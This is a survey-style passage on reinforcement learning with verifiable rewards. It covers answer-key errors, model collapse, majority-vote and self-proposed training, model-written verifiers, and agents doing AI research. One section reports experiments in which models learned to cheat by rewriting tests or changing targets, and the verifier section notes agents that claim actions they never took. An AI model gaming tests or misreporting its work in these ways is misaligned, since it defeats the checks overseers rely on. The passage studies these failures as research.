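Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on synthetic word problems. They pretrained the models on problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used reinforcement learning to train them on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

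On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems harder than any in pretraining. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning produces new abilities, because the studies that found none used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining already covers well.

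The same experiments show how a gap in pretraining can block later learning. Two problems can have the same arithmetic but different settings, such as a zoo and a school. When a setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model's skills did not carry over to it during reinforcement learning, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that setting. When the setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations, although the model had seen the setting only in the simplest problems during pretraining. The models had 100 million parameters, so the 1% threshold probably does not apply to large ones.

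A harder test uses a kind of task that the base model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a task from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems and solved none, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%.

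Ordinary GRPO failed on these problems too, as expected. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that no algorithm of this type can progress if the base model produces no correct answers. Sun and colleagues got around this by changing the reward. They first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. That reward soon stopped helping, when almost no programs passed every test, so they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose sharply, ending at nearly 100%.

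This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before, but people had designed the training. They wrote 742 problems of one type, with tests that could recognize a partial solution. In separate experiments on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and combinations of them, but did worst on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

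Part of the dispute is over what "cannot solve" means. A language model gives almost any response some tiny probability, so the phrase always means "did not solve within some number of attempts". In a self-improvement loop, RLVR can make a correct response common if one turns up within the number of samples the loop has the compute to draw. Otherwise, someone has to supply easier tasks, partial credit or examples from elsewhere.

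### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a reward can raise scores even when it carries no information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi recount that random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little. This is surprising because a random reward has a $J$ of zero, which should bring no progress.

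One explanation is that the Qwen models had already learned good reasoning habits in pretraining, and any kind of reinforcement makes these habits more frequent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests how this can happen even with random rewards. With the usual clipping of updates, such training mainly changes how varied the responses are. If they become less varied, the model gives its most likely answer more often. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, sampling less randomly also helped the Qwen model without further training.

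Another explanation is that the models had seen the benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning about a problem to recalling a stored answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers acknowledged possible contamination, because the training and validation problems in MATH closely resemble each other.

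Others point to the strength of the model. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its responses become less varied, it will move toward answering correctly every time. A weaker model that gives the same wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30% of the time would move toward the wrong one. So the same random rewards could help a strong model and harm a weak one.

One experiment makes it unlikely that contamination is the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an intermediate version of OLMo-2, an open model outside the Qwen family, on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. When the strings came with a standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The random strings alone produced a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same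 pattern, which suggests the effect is not limited to Qwen. The instruction also told the model how to lay out its final answer, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

The three explanations are compatible, and in each the gain comes from something the model had before RLVR. A higher score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. Training a second copy with random or format-only rewards gives a fairer baseline, especially for Qwen models, which most research on verifier errors uses.

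### Where training tasks come from

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of tasks. In the overtraining experiments by Chen and colleagues, problems that the model solved on at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0% of the training at first and 64.3% by the end. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. To keep improving, a model needs a continuing supply of tasks hard enough to be useful.

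The supply of training tasks is uneven because people tend to collect tasks whose answers are easy to check. All 20 models in Yang's comparison had trained on competition mathematics. Among the models whose developers report the makeup of their reinforcement learning data, only one had more than about 1% physics. Five of the starting models were right on 85% to 91% of the MATH-500 solutions they completed, but on only 21% to 56% of the physics solutions. Physics problems require the solver to decide which principles and effects matter before doing any algebra, a skill that mathematics problems rarely exercise.

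Adding the missing knowledge during training did not easily make up for this. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems it almost never solved, and supplied the physical setup in five ways, including hints and a teacher's derivation. None clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems, though the experiment was small.

Programs and language models can generate many tasks from a few that people have designed. For the bouncing-ball simulation tasks in BouncingSim, Sun and colleagues wrote templates that vary settings such as the container's shape and the objects' speed, and an existing physics engine computed the correct answers. For competitive programming, they chose five to seven problems for each of five algorithms. An expert supplied the solution strategy, and a language model rewrote the story around each problem. They kept a new version only if a slow but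 simple solution passed all its tests. This produced about 500 problems per algorithm.

For database queries, the tests came from the results of running each candidate query rather than from the language model's output. A model then rewrote the question from the query so that the two matched. These checks catch inconsistencies between a question and its answer, but they can't show whether the problems cover the skills that matter. That still depends on the examples and categories that people picked.

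Realistic coding environments seem to take more work than generated puzzles. Repairing SWE-bench Pro, for example, took 404 engineer-hours. Puzzles take less work because a program can compute the answers, so the difference in effort also pushes training toward such tasks.

### Wrong answers in the key

The same Shao study also reported that a model trained on an answer key in which every answer was wrong came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the key and found that many of its "wrong" answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated these answers, and a checker had marked them as errors because they were written differently from the reference or because a problem had more than one valid answer. Zhu and Kang used language models and manual checks to remove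 16.4% of the examples, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong key and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers. The model trained on the wrong key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Smaller amounts of error did less damage, but every level lowered accuracy, and with 10% of the answers wrong it was already 1.5 points lower.

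Wrong answers in the key do more harm when they match the model's own mistakes than random reward flips do at a moderate rate, because the key rewards the same error every time. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 408 half the time and 398 a third of the time. If the verifier flips 20% of its rewards at random, 408 still earns more on average than 398. If the key lists 398, training rewards the wrong answer and penalizes the right one every time the question comes up, and the model already gives 398 often enough to provide plenty of examples to reinforce. If the key listed 7,301, it would probably have no effect on this question, since no response would match it.

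Rewards in the experiment fit this account. The average training reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong key as with the correct one, because the model could easily reproduce its own mistakes. Its responses also became shorter and less varied. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run with the wrong key was going better.

Random answers did even more damage and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This seems to conflict with the 7,301 example, but a random answer will sometimes match a guess. In a group of 16 responses, a single rewarded response gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible. Training may therefore have strongly reinforced a few guesses unrelated to the problem. Zhu and Kang did not test random reward flips, so this comparison rests on other studies with different settings.

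Errors in the answer key can also apparently make RLVR narrow a model's abilities instead of widening them. The model trained on correct answers beat its base in pass@k at every k tested, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues reported. The model trained on wrong answers beat the base only at k = 1 and was up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts.

Real answer keys contain such errors too. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset of database queries, and corrected the 372 that had mistakes. One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version than on the original. When training on the original data, none of the algorithm changes they tried gave a consistent improvement. Making these corrections requires people who can recognize a wrong query.

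### Training on a model's own output

Developers often supplement scarce human data with model-written text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a model on the output of the one before. The result was what researchers call model collapse, in which rare kinds of text disappeared first and later versions produced increasingly uniform and inaccurate output.

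Sampling alone is enough to make rare kinds of text start to disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and each version trains on 1,000 texts sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first sample contains no such text is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Once the rare kind is gone, no later version can bring it back. Even if each version copies the proportions in its data perfectly, the rare kind has a 73% chance of disappearing within five rounds.

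In this example each version's output replaces the earlier training data, which few developers would do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human data and add generated data to it. The rare text then stays in every version's training set, although its share shrinks with each addition.

Verification is another defence. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the good examples from synthetic data prevents collapse and lets performance keep improving as the amount of data grows. For example, if 60% of a model's solutions are correct and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, then by the precision formula about 96% of the accepted solutions are correct. The next version then learns from data in which about 4% of the solutions are wrong, down from 40% before selection.

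Selection keeps errors from building up, but because it only removes outputs, it cannot restore a kind of solution that the model no longer produces. It may even speed up the loss of variety, as Song and colleagues found when models filtered their own answers. A loop that runs for many rounds therefore needs both a verifier and an outside source of variety, such as the original human data.

### Cheating in the training examples

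Even a small number of bad examples that slip past a verifier can affect a model much later. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a number game. The model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can change both files, it can cheat by making the test always pass or by changing the target. A separate check of the arithmetic, not used in training, showed whether each solution was real.

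Many developers train a model on a stronger model's solutions before using reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues did this with solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept were cheats, which the filter could not remove because they had been written to pass the same test.

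Without these examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, while the other six improved at the game itself. After training on the examples, those six still almost never cheated, so a test then would have found little cheating. Reinforcement learning then led some of them to cheat more often. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

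The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without them, changed the target to a number it could reach. In a further experiment, three small models started cheating earlier when cheats made up a higher share of the examples. The total was fixed at 2,000, so the share of cheats must have caused the difference. The original comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to cheating, because the extra training also changed other things about the models.

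Removing the cheats would have been easy in this game because a program can check the arithmetic exactly, but for most coding tasks the only filter available is the same test that the model can fool. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried to make training less sensitive to such examples. It used the same game with cheats in 10% of the demonstrations, and a model trained with plain RLVR quickly learned to exploit the test. A model trained with VARL, a method that combines the test's reward with a signal from the demonstrations, cheated very little and solved almost as many problems as a model trained on the exact arithmetic check. Most of the demonstrations still contained no cheats, and the paper does not claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

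## Whether AI can supply its own verifiers, rewards and tasks

People write answer keys, tests and training problems slowly and have to fix many of them, so several research groups have tried to have models supply these inputs instead. The reward is the easiest input to replace, because a model can always compare its own answers with one another.

### Rewards from a majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on questions that came without an answer key. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has four steps:

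1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses, and the updated model votes again the next time the question comes up.

They ran this on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on the science questions of GPQA. In a run with a smaller Qwen model, average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote score. The model therefore did more than learn to repeat its original majority answers, and its majority votes became more accurate as it improved.

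At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. A wrong response correctly gets a reward of zero whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 ten times, giving 398 twice and eight other wrong answers once each. The label is 398, which is wrong, but eight of the ten rewards are correct. Lucky hits were common because the untrained model's mistakes were scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

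The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. When the label is wrong, every rewarded response is wrong, and any correct response gets no reward. In the example, GRPO gives each response of 398 an advantage of 2 and every other response −0.5. On that question $J$ is negative, so training pushes the model toward the mistake. The useful signal has to come from questions where the majority is right, and from habits that help on all questions.

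Some of those habits have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the model's gain probably came from finishing its answers. The questions may also have been in its training data. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama still gained 15 points on MATH-500 from majority voting, which memorization does not easily explain.

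Majority voting also helps least on the hardest problems, where help would be most valuable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest.

### Why self-generated rewards run out

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, asked what happens when such training continues on a larger scale. They studied rewards based on agreement, such as majority voting, and rewards based on confidence, such as the probability a model assigns to its own words. Their analysis of majority voting starts from the share $p$ of responses that give the majority answer. If training optimized the reward fully before the next vote, that share would become

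$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta$ = 1, an answer that starts with 40% of the responses would go to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates cover only part of this distance at each step, but they head the same way. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right, so training makes the model surer of whatever it already preferred. As in model collapse, the rarer answers disappear.

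The proof assumes that the majority answer to a question never changes. Experiments on single problems suggest that this is usually close to true. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time with a confidence reward, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three. But learning also carried over between problems. When they trained the model separately on six problems where the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two unrelated problems that it had been getting wrong. This probably explains how a model can become more accurate than its original majority vote.

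On a set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched training on the correct answers, but its accuracy then fell. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the majority-vote reward kept rising. When He and colleagues tuned five self-generated rewards separately, performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

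The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of the probabilities of all the words in a response made the model's answers too brief, because each extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty favours text that is easy to predict, and the model began to repeat itself. Majority voting degraded more slowly because it depends only on the final answer.

Average scores can hide the damage for a while. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, although their average accuracy stayed level or rose. The models had become more consistent on the problems they could still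 solve. Two warning signs can be checked without an answer key: the leading answer's share of the responses and how often the leading answer has recently changed.

He and colleagues found that training with majority voting stayed stable for all 600 steps they ran when they used 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when they used 512 or more. Accuracy on two competitions even rose after training on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. Small sets seem to change the model too little to do general harm, which fits the early success of majority voting on competitions with a few dozen questions.

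The starting model matters as well. A Qwen model that had already learned from long worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training. For an untuned Qwen model of the same size, the figure fell almost to zero by step 200. He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR, with less than a fifth of the computation. They define collapse by the share of correct rewards, which can't be calculated without correct answers, although they describe the method as needing none.

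Self-grading worked better on Countdown, the number game that Khalifa and colleagues used to study cheating, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In a study by He and colleagues, models judged whether their own expressions hit the target and were trained on these verdicts. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting its own mistakes as a judge, then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A model without instruction tuning succeeded with only one of two wordings of the judging instructions, while an instruction-tuned model succeeded with both.

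### How much outside checking is enough

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a majority vote only to propose an answer, and checks separately whether it is right. Software translates the question and the winning answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. If the proof succeeds, the responses that gave this answer earn a reward. Each group of responses needs only one such check, which limits the computation required.

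The proof attempt often fails. Rewarding the majority answer anyway would bring back the original problem, and giving every response zero would produce no update. Chen and colleagues instead penalize the majority answer and divide a small reward among the other answers according to how many responses gave each one. Suppose six of ten responses give 398, three give 408 and one gives 418, and Lean cannot prove 398. With their penalty setting at 0.5, each 398 gets −0.12, each 408 gets 0.28 and the 418 gets −0.12, so the rewards add up to zero. But a proof attempt can also fail when the majority is right, because the translation went wrong or the search ran out of time, and training then penalizes the correct answer.

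Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the method roughly matched training on correct answers for three models, averaged over nine benchmarks. One model scored 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with correct answers. The method did this even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, which fits the finding that training still works despite errors the model can't learn to trigger.

Two other experiments needed even less outside information. In one cited by Gupta and Joshi, the developers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems and used majority voting for the rest. This prevented collapse when they chose the 20% deliberately, but not when they chose it at random. Labeling random problems is probably inefficient because most of the correct labels match the majority answer. In another study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the majority was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions,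 so labeling questions at random would have changed nothing roughly three times in four.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses popular wrong answers, which gain votes in every training round because they are rewarded. Its remedy is to give extra votes to responses that pass a check by an outside tool. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the approved responses were correct, but training on the weighted votes beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

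A made-up example shows how such a poor check can help. Of twelve responses, four give 398, three give the correct 408, and the other five all differ. The tool approves two of the 408s, one 398 and three of the others, so only a third of its approvals are right. If an approved response counts as three votes, 408 wins by seven to six. The tool only has to approve the correct answer more often than the leading wrong one. Throwing out every response the tool rejected made results worse, probably because a single mistaken approval can then decide the label.

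Existing problems with known answers are another source of outside information. The method in *Learning on the Job* (2025) trains on the tasks in a given collection that are most relevant to the target questions. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but not for the strongest model tested, whose votes were presumably right more often. For Qwen3-8B, using the two methods in sequence gave the best results in mathematics.

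### Models that invent their own tasks

None of these methods replaces the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both write its training tasks and solve them. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The model sees two of the three parts and has to work out the third:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
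- In abduction, it finds an input that would produce the output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits the inputs and outputs.

For a deduction task, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input. If the program finishes without an error, its output becomes the reference answer, so people do not have to write or check an answer key.

The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a proposed task on a share $\bar{r}$ of several attempts, the proposal earns

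$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per task, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and zero for one solved every time or never. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The training signal in GRPO is strongest for tasks with a success rate near one half, so those tasks do not receive the highest proposer reward.

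The method raised the mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on programs. Averaged over coding and mathematics, it beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-collected examples by 1.8 points. Larger models gained more, with 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Qwen models can improve in mathematics under many kinds of reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may come from ability they already had. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from human text and code.

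People still chose Python as the verifier, defined the three kinds of task, and wrote the rule for comparing values and the formula for a task's usefulness. They also set penalties of 0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a badly formatted one. None of these choices is specific to a particular problem, so the number of tasks can grow without further human work. But every task is a program with a result that Python can compute. Running the program shows whether an answer follows from it, but not whether the program is worth reasoning about.

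R-Zero, another system from 2025, also has the model invent questions, but takes the reference answers from a majority vote. According to He and colleagues, the proposer gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and loses reward for repeating itself. The 50% target suits GRPO better than Absolute Zero's target, but it also steers training toward questions where the solver is unsure, and a majority vote is less reliable on those than on questions where nearly all the responses agree. R-Zero's solver learns from the same kind of reward that collapsed in the longer runs, so it probably has a similar limit, although He and colleagues did not train R-Zero itself.

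Later designs mostly change the proposer's reward. SQLM rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and CPMobius rewards a "coach" model for changes in the performance of the model it trains. SeRL gives the proposer no reward and filters its questions with simple rules. All three still need a trustworthy way to grade the answers.

Other projects find tasks that a calculation can check. LADDER trains models on integrals, which are hard to solve but easy to check numerically at a few points. AlphaProof trained on millions of mathematical problems that software had translated into formal statements. He et al. argue that such checks, unlike votes, stay reliable as the model improves. This is true of an interpreter or a sound proof checker, but not of a limited test suite, because incorrect programs from stronger models pass it more often than those from weaker models.

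### Models that write verifiers

Most tasks from everyday work come with no computable answer or test suite to check attempts against. Zhang and colleagues built Veritas for such tasks. It is a harness that has a coding agent write a verifier for each task. The agent sees the task description and the starting state of the environment, but not a reference solution, the official tests or anyone's attempt. The verifier is a program that returns a pass or a fail for each attempt.

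Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a header that lists and ranks the evidence available when the verifier runs, which often differs from what the coding agent can see while writing the verifier. For example, a customer-service agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, so the verifier has to check the database before relying on the conversation.

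Second, a library of 19,603 rules covers finance, law, airlines and banking. It supplies requirements not stated in the task, such as asking for confirmation before making a refund. The agent looks up only the rules that apply, and only for tasks where the verifier will have a record of what was said and done.

The third addition is nine short principles for the agent to follow when writing verifiers. They include judging results instead of methods, failing any attempt that only claims success, making each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong work, and making sure the finished file loads.

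Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting verdicts with those of each benchmark's official verifier. Their measure, based on Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, so a verifier that agrees 90% of the time where chance alone would give 50% scores 0.8. A missing verdict counts as a wrong one. All the harnesses in this comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2:

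| Benchmark | Veritas | Same agent without the additions | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

The two lower rows are the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues designed the additions using tasks from the other two benchmarks. For τ²-bench, the library's airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark, and its banking rules came from the benchmark's policy documents. Removing the library lowered the τ²-bench score from 0.787 to 0.472, so the additions might help much less in a new field without such a library.

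The advantage also depended on the model. Veritas beat each vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI beat Veritas on the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare. A more capable model may need less of this guidance, but the evidence is weak, since there was only one exception and each configuration ran only once.

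These verifiers were too strict, as model-written tests tend to be, and on Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the agent the header and library without the nine principles for using them made this worse. On τ²-bench, that version scored 0.250, compared with 0.563 for the plain agent, because the agent added more checks and they rejected more correct work. Such strictness would probably harm a self-improvement loop less than leniency would, since wrongful rejections mostly slow learning. But each verifier checks only one task, and if it rejects every correct solution, the model gets no reward for solving that task.

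Zhang and colleagues also used a self-improvement loop on Veritas itself. In each round, a model or one of the researchers proposed one edit to the harness, and software rejected edits that named a task or benchmark. The loop kept an edit only if it raised agreement with the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks, which happened in four of 32 rounds. Two of these edits added principles, one about using the weakest sufficient comparison and one about checking the finished file. The other two helped deliver verifiers on benchmarks outside the main comparison.

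So the official, human-written verifiers determined which automatic changes counted as progress. Zhang and colleagues first tested these verifiers on correct, empty and deliberately damaged solutions and reviewed unexpected verdicts by hand, which exposed faults in the official verifiers too. Any faults the researchers missed remained part of the standard, and a generated verifier lost points when it was rightly stricter than the official one.

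### Whether human input shrinks or only moves

On a hopeful reading, people supply less in each case, and what they supply is more general. One interpreter and three kinds of task replace thousands of written problems. Nine principles and a library replace a separate verifier for every task, and labels for a fifth of the questions work nearly as well as a full answer key.

On a more sceptical reading, each level inherits the errors of the one above. Official verdicts shaped the edits to Veritas, so a consistent fault in those verdicts could have become a rule for writing new verifiers. In JURY-RL, a wrong answer can pass as proved if it is badly translated into Lean. Adding another automatic level does not remove such errors, because its verdicts also have to be checked.

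Both readings are partly correct, and the experiments on verifier errors suggest how to reconcile them. Faults confined to single tasks did little harm to training, but rewarding one keyword on every question ruined it. People who write general rules instead of individual tests make fewer mistakes in total, but each mistake affects every task that uses the rule. If one of the nine principles led all the verifiers to trust a file that the agent can edit, a model could learn a single trick that works on every task. Such a fault would also be easier to fix, if someone noticed it, because it comes from one general rule.

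Noticing a fault takes evidence from outside the level where it lies. Comparing verifiers with different weaknesses can supply some of that evidence. On Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that generated verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct work, while official ones more often accept wrong work. Limited reviewing time is therefore well spent on the attempts where the two disagree. This saves effort in the same way as collecting labels only for selected questions, but it works only if the reviewers can recognize correct work.

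For mathematics and code, the human labour per task has clearly fallen. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether AI can replace people's judgement of what is worth measuring, because people had decided that beforehand in every one. Nobody yet knows how well a loop would run on generated verifiers either, since Zhang and colleagues have not trained or selected anything with theirs. Those verifiers led the best ordinary harness by between 0.03 and 0.08, and a more accurate verifier does not always train a much better model. Veritas also wrongly rejected 55% of reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, which could matter more than its lead over other harnesses.

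## How tightly human measures limit automated AI research today

AI companies already use their own models throughout their research, so if human-made measures hold that research back, the effect should show in how fast the companies progress and in what their agents can do alone. The evidence can look contradictory because people use "limit" in three ways. A limit on speed slows research, as when agents finish an experiment in an hour and then wait a day for someone to check it. A limit on direction leaves a system able to pursue a goal quickly but unable to choose good goals or notice when one has stopped being useful. A limit on final capability is a level that the process can't pass however long it runs. In Lu's experiment, for example, no amount of search could produce a program that the permission list ruled out.

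A limit on speed can be severe without stopping progress. If people must do a share $h$ of the work at their old pace and AI does the rest instantly, the project can run at most $1/h$ times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. AI can therefore at most double the pace if people must do half the work, and increase it at most 20-fold if they must do 5%.

### Research tasks that come with a score

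In 2026, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). A strong model learns from labels written by a weaker one, which stands in for a future model learning from people less capable than itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how several agents worked in parallel on ways to train the strong model, while software scored each attempt by the resulting model's performance. The Anthropic researchers reported that the agents outperformed humans in a limited comparison.

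People had already chosen the problem and the score when the agents started. Measuring the strong model's performance also requires questions with known answers, whereas weak supervision matters most where nobody knows the answers. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can speed up work toward a fixed goal, but much weaker evidence that their methods would help with the problem that the goal represents.

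Agents have done less well where people had already worked hard to improve the same score. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. To compare the cost of further progress, METR estimated that a 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It based this estimate on interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each record. Each agent started from an advanced record and could spend up to $10,000.

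The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, which would have cost people roughly $2,500 to $3,750, though METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the agents' ideas, though many were not very original. Kirgis and colleagues list a different experiment in which agents searched NanoGPT training settings on a large scale, and its developers reported that the agents beat their human baseline. The amount of search and the starting point evidently matter a good deal.

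Noise is a common source of false progress in this kind of research. Suppose timings of the same program vary by 0.5% (one standard deviation), and an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing. On average, the best of them will look about 1.25% faster, which is as large as the real gains in METR's test. An agent that keeps whatever scores best would build its next attempt on that useless change. Timing the change again removes the error, because a lucky measurement rarely repeats, but it uses compute that could have been used to test new ideas.

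Training a model to follow instructions is closer to the work of an AI company. Developers do this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) compares models post-trained by an agent with the official version that the developer released. The measure is the share of the gap that the agent closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{agent's model} - \text{starting model}}{\text{official model} - \text{starting model}}$$

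Working alone, the agent closed 48.6% of the gap. The experimenters then gave it a journal of its plans and results, a library of skills drawn from training software documentation, and a second agent that diagnosed each trained version. With these aids it closed 75.1%, averaged over three runs on three benchmarks. If the starting model scored 20 and the official one 60, the agent's model would score about 39 without the aids and 50 with them.

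The aids led the agent to run shorter training jobs, check them more often and finish more experiments on the same budget. So one thing agents lacked was practical knowledge that someone could write down, and this limit should weaken as people and agents accumulate notes. The benchmarks were fixed, so the experiment does not test whether the agent could choose what to train for.

Companies also report saving time in real projects. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They add that this contribution does not appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks.

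### Research questions without a score

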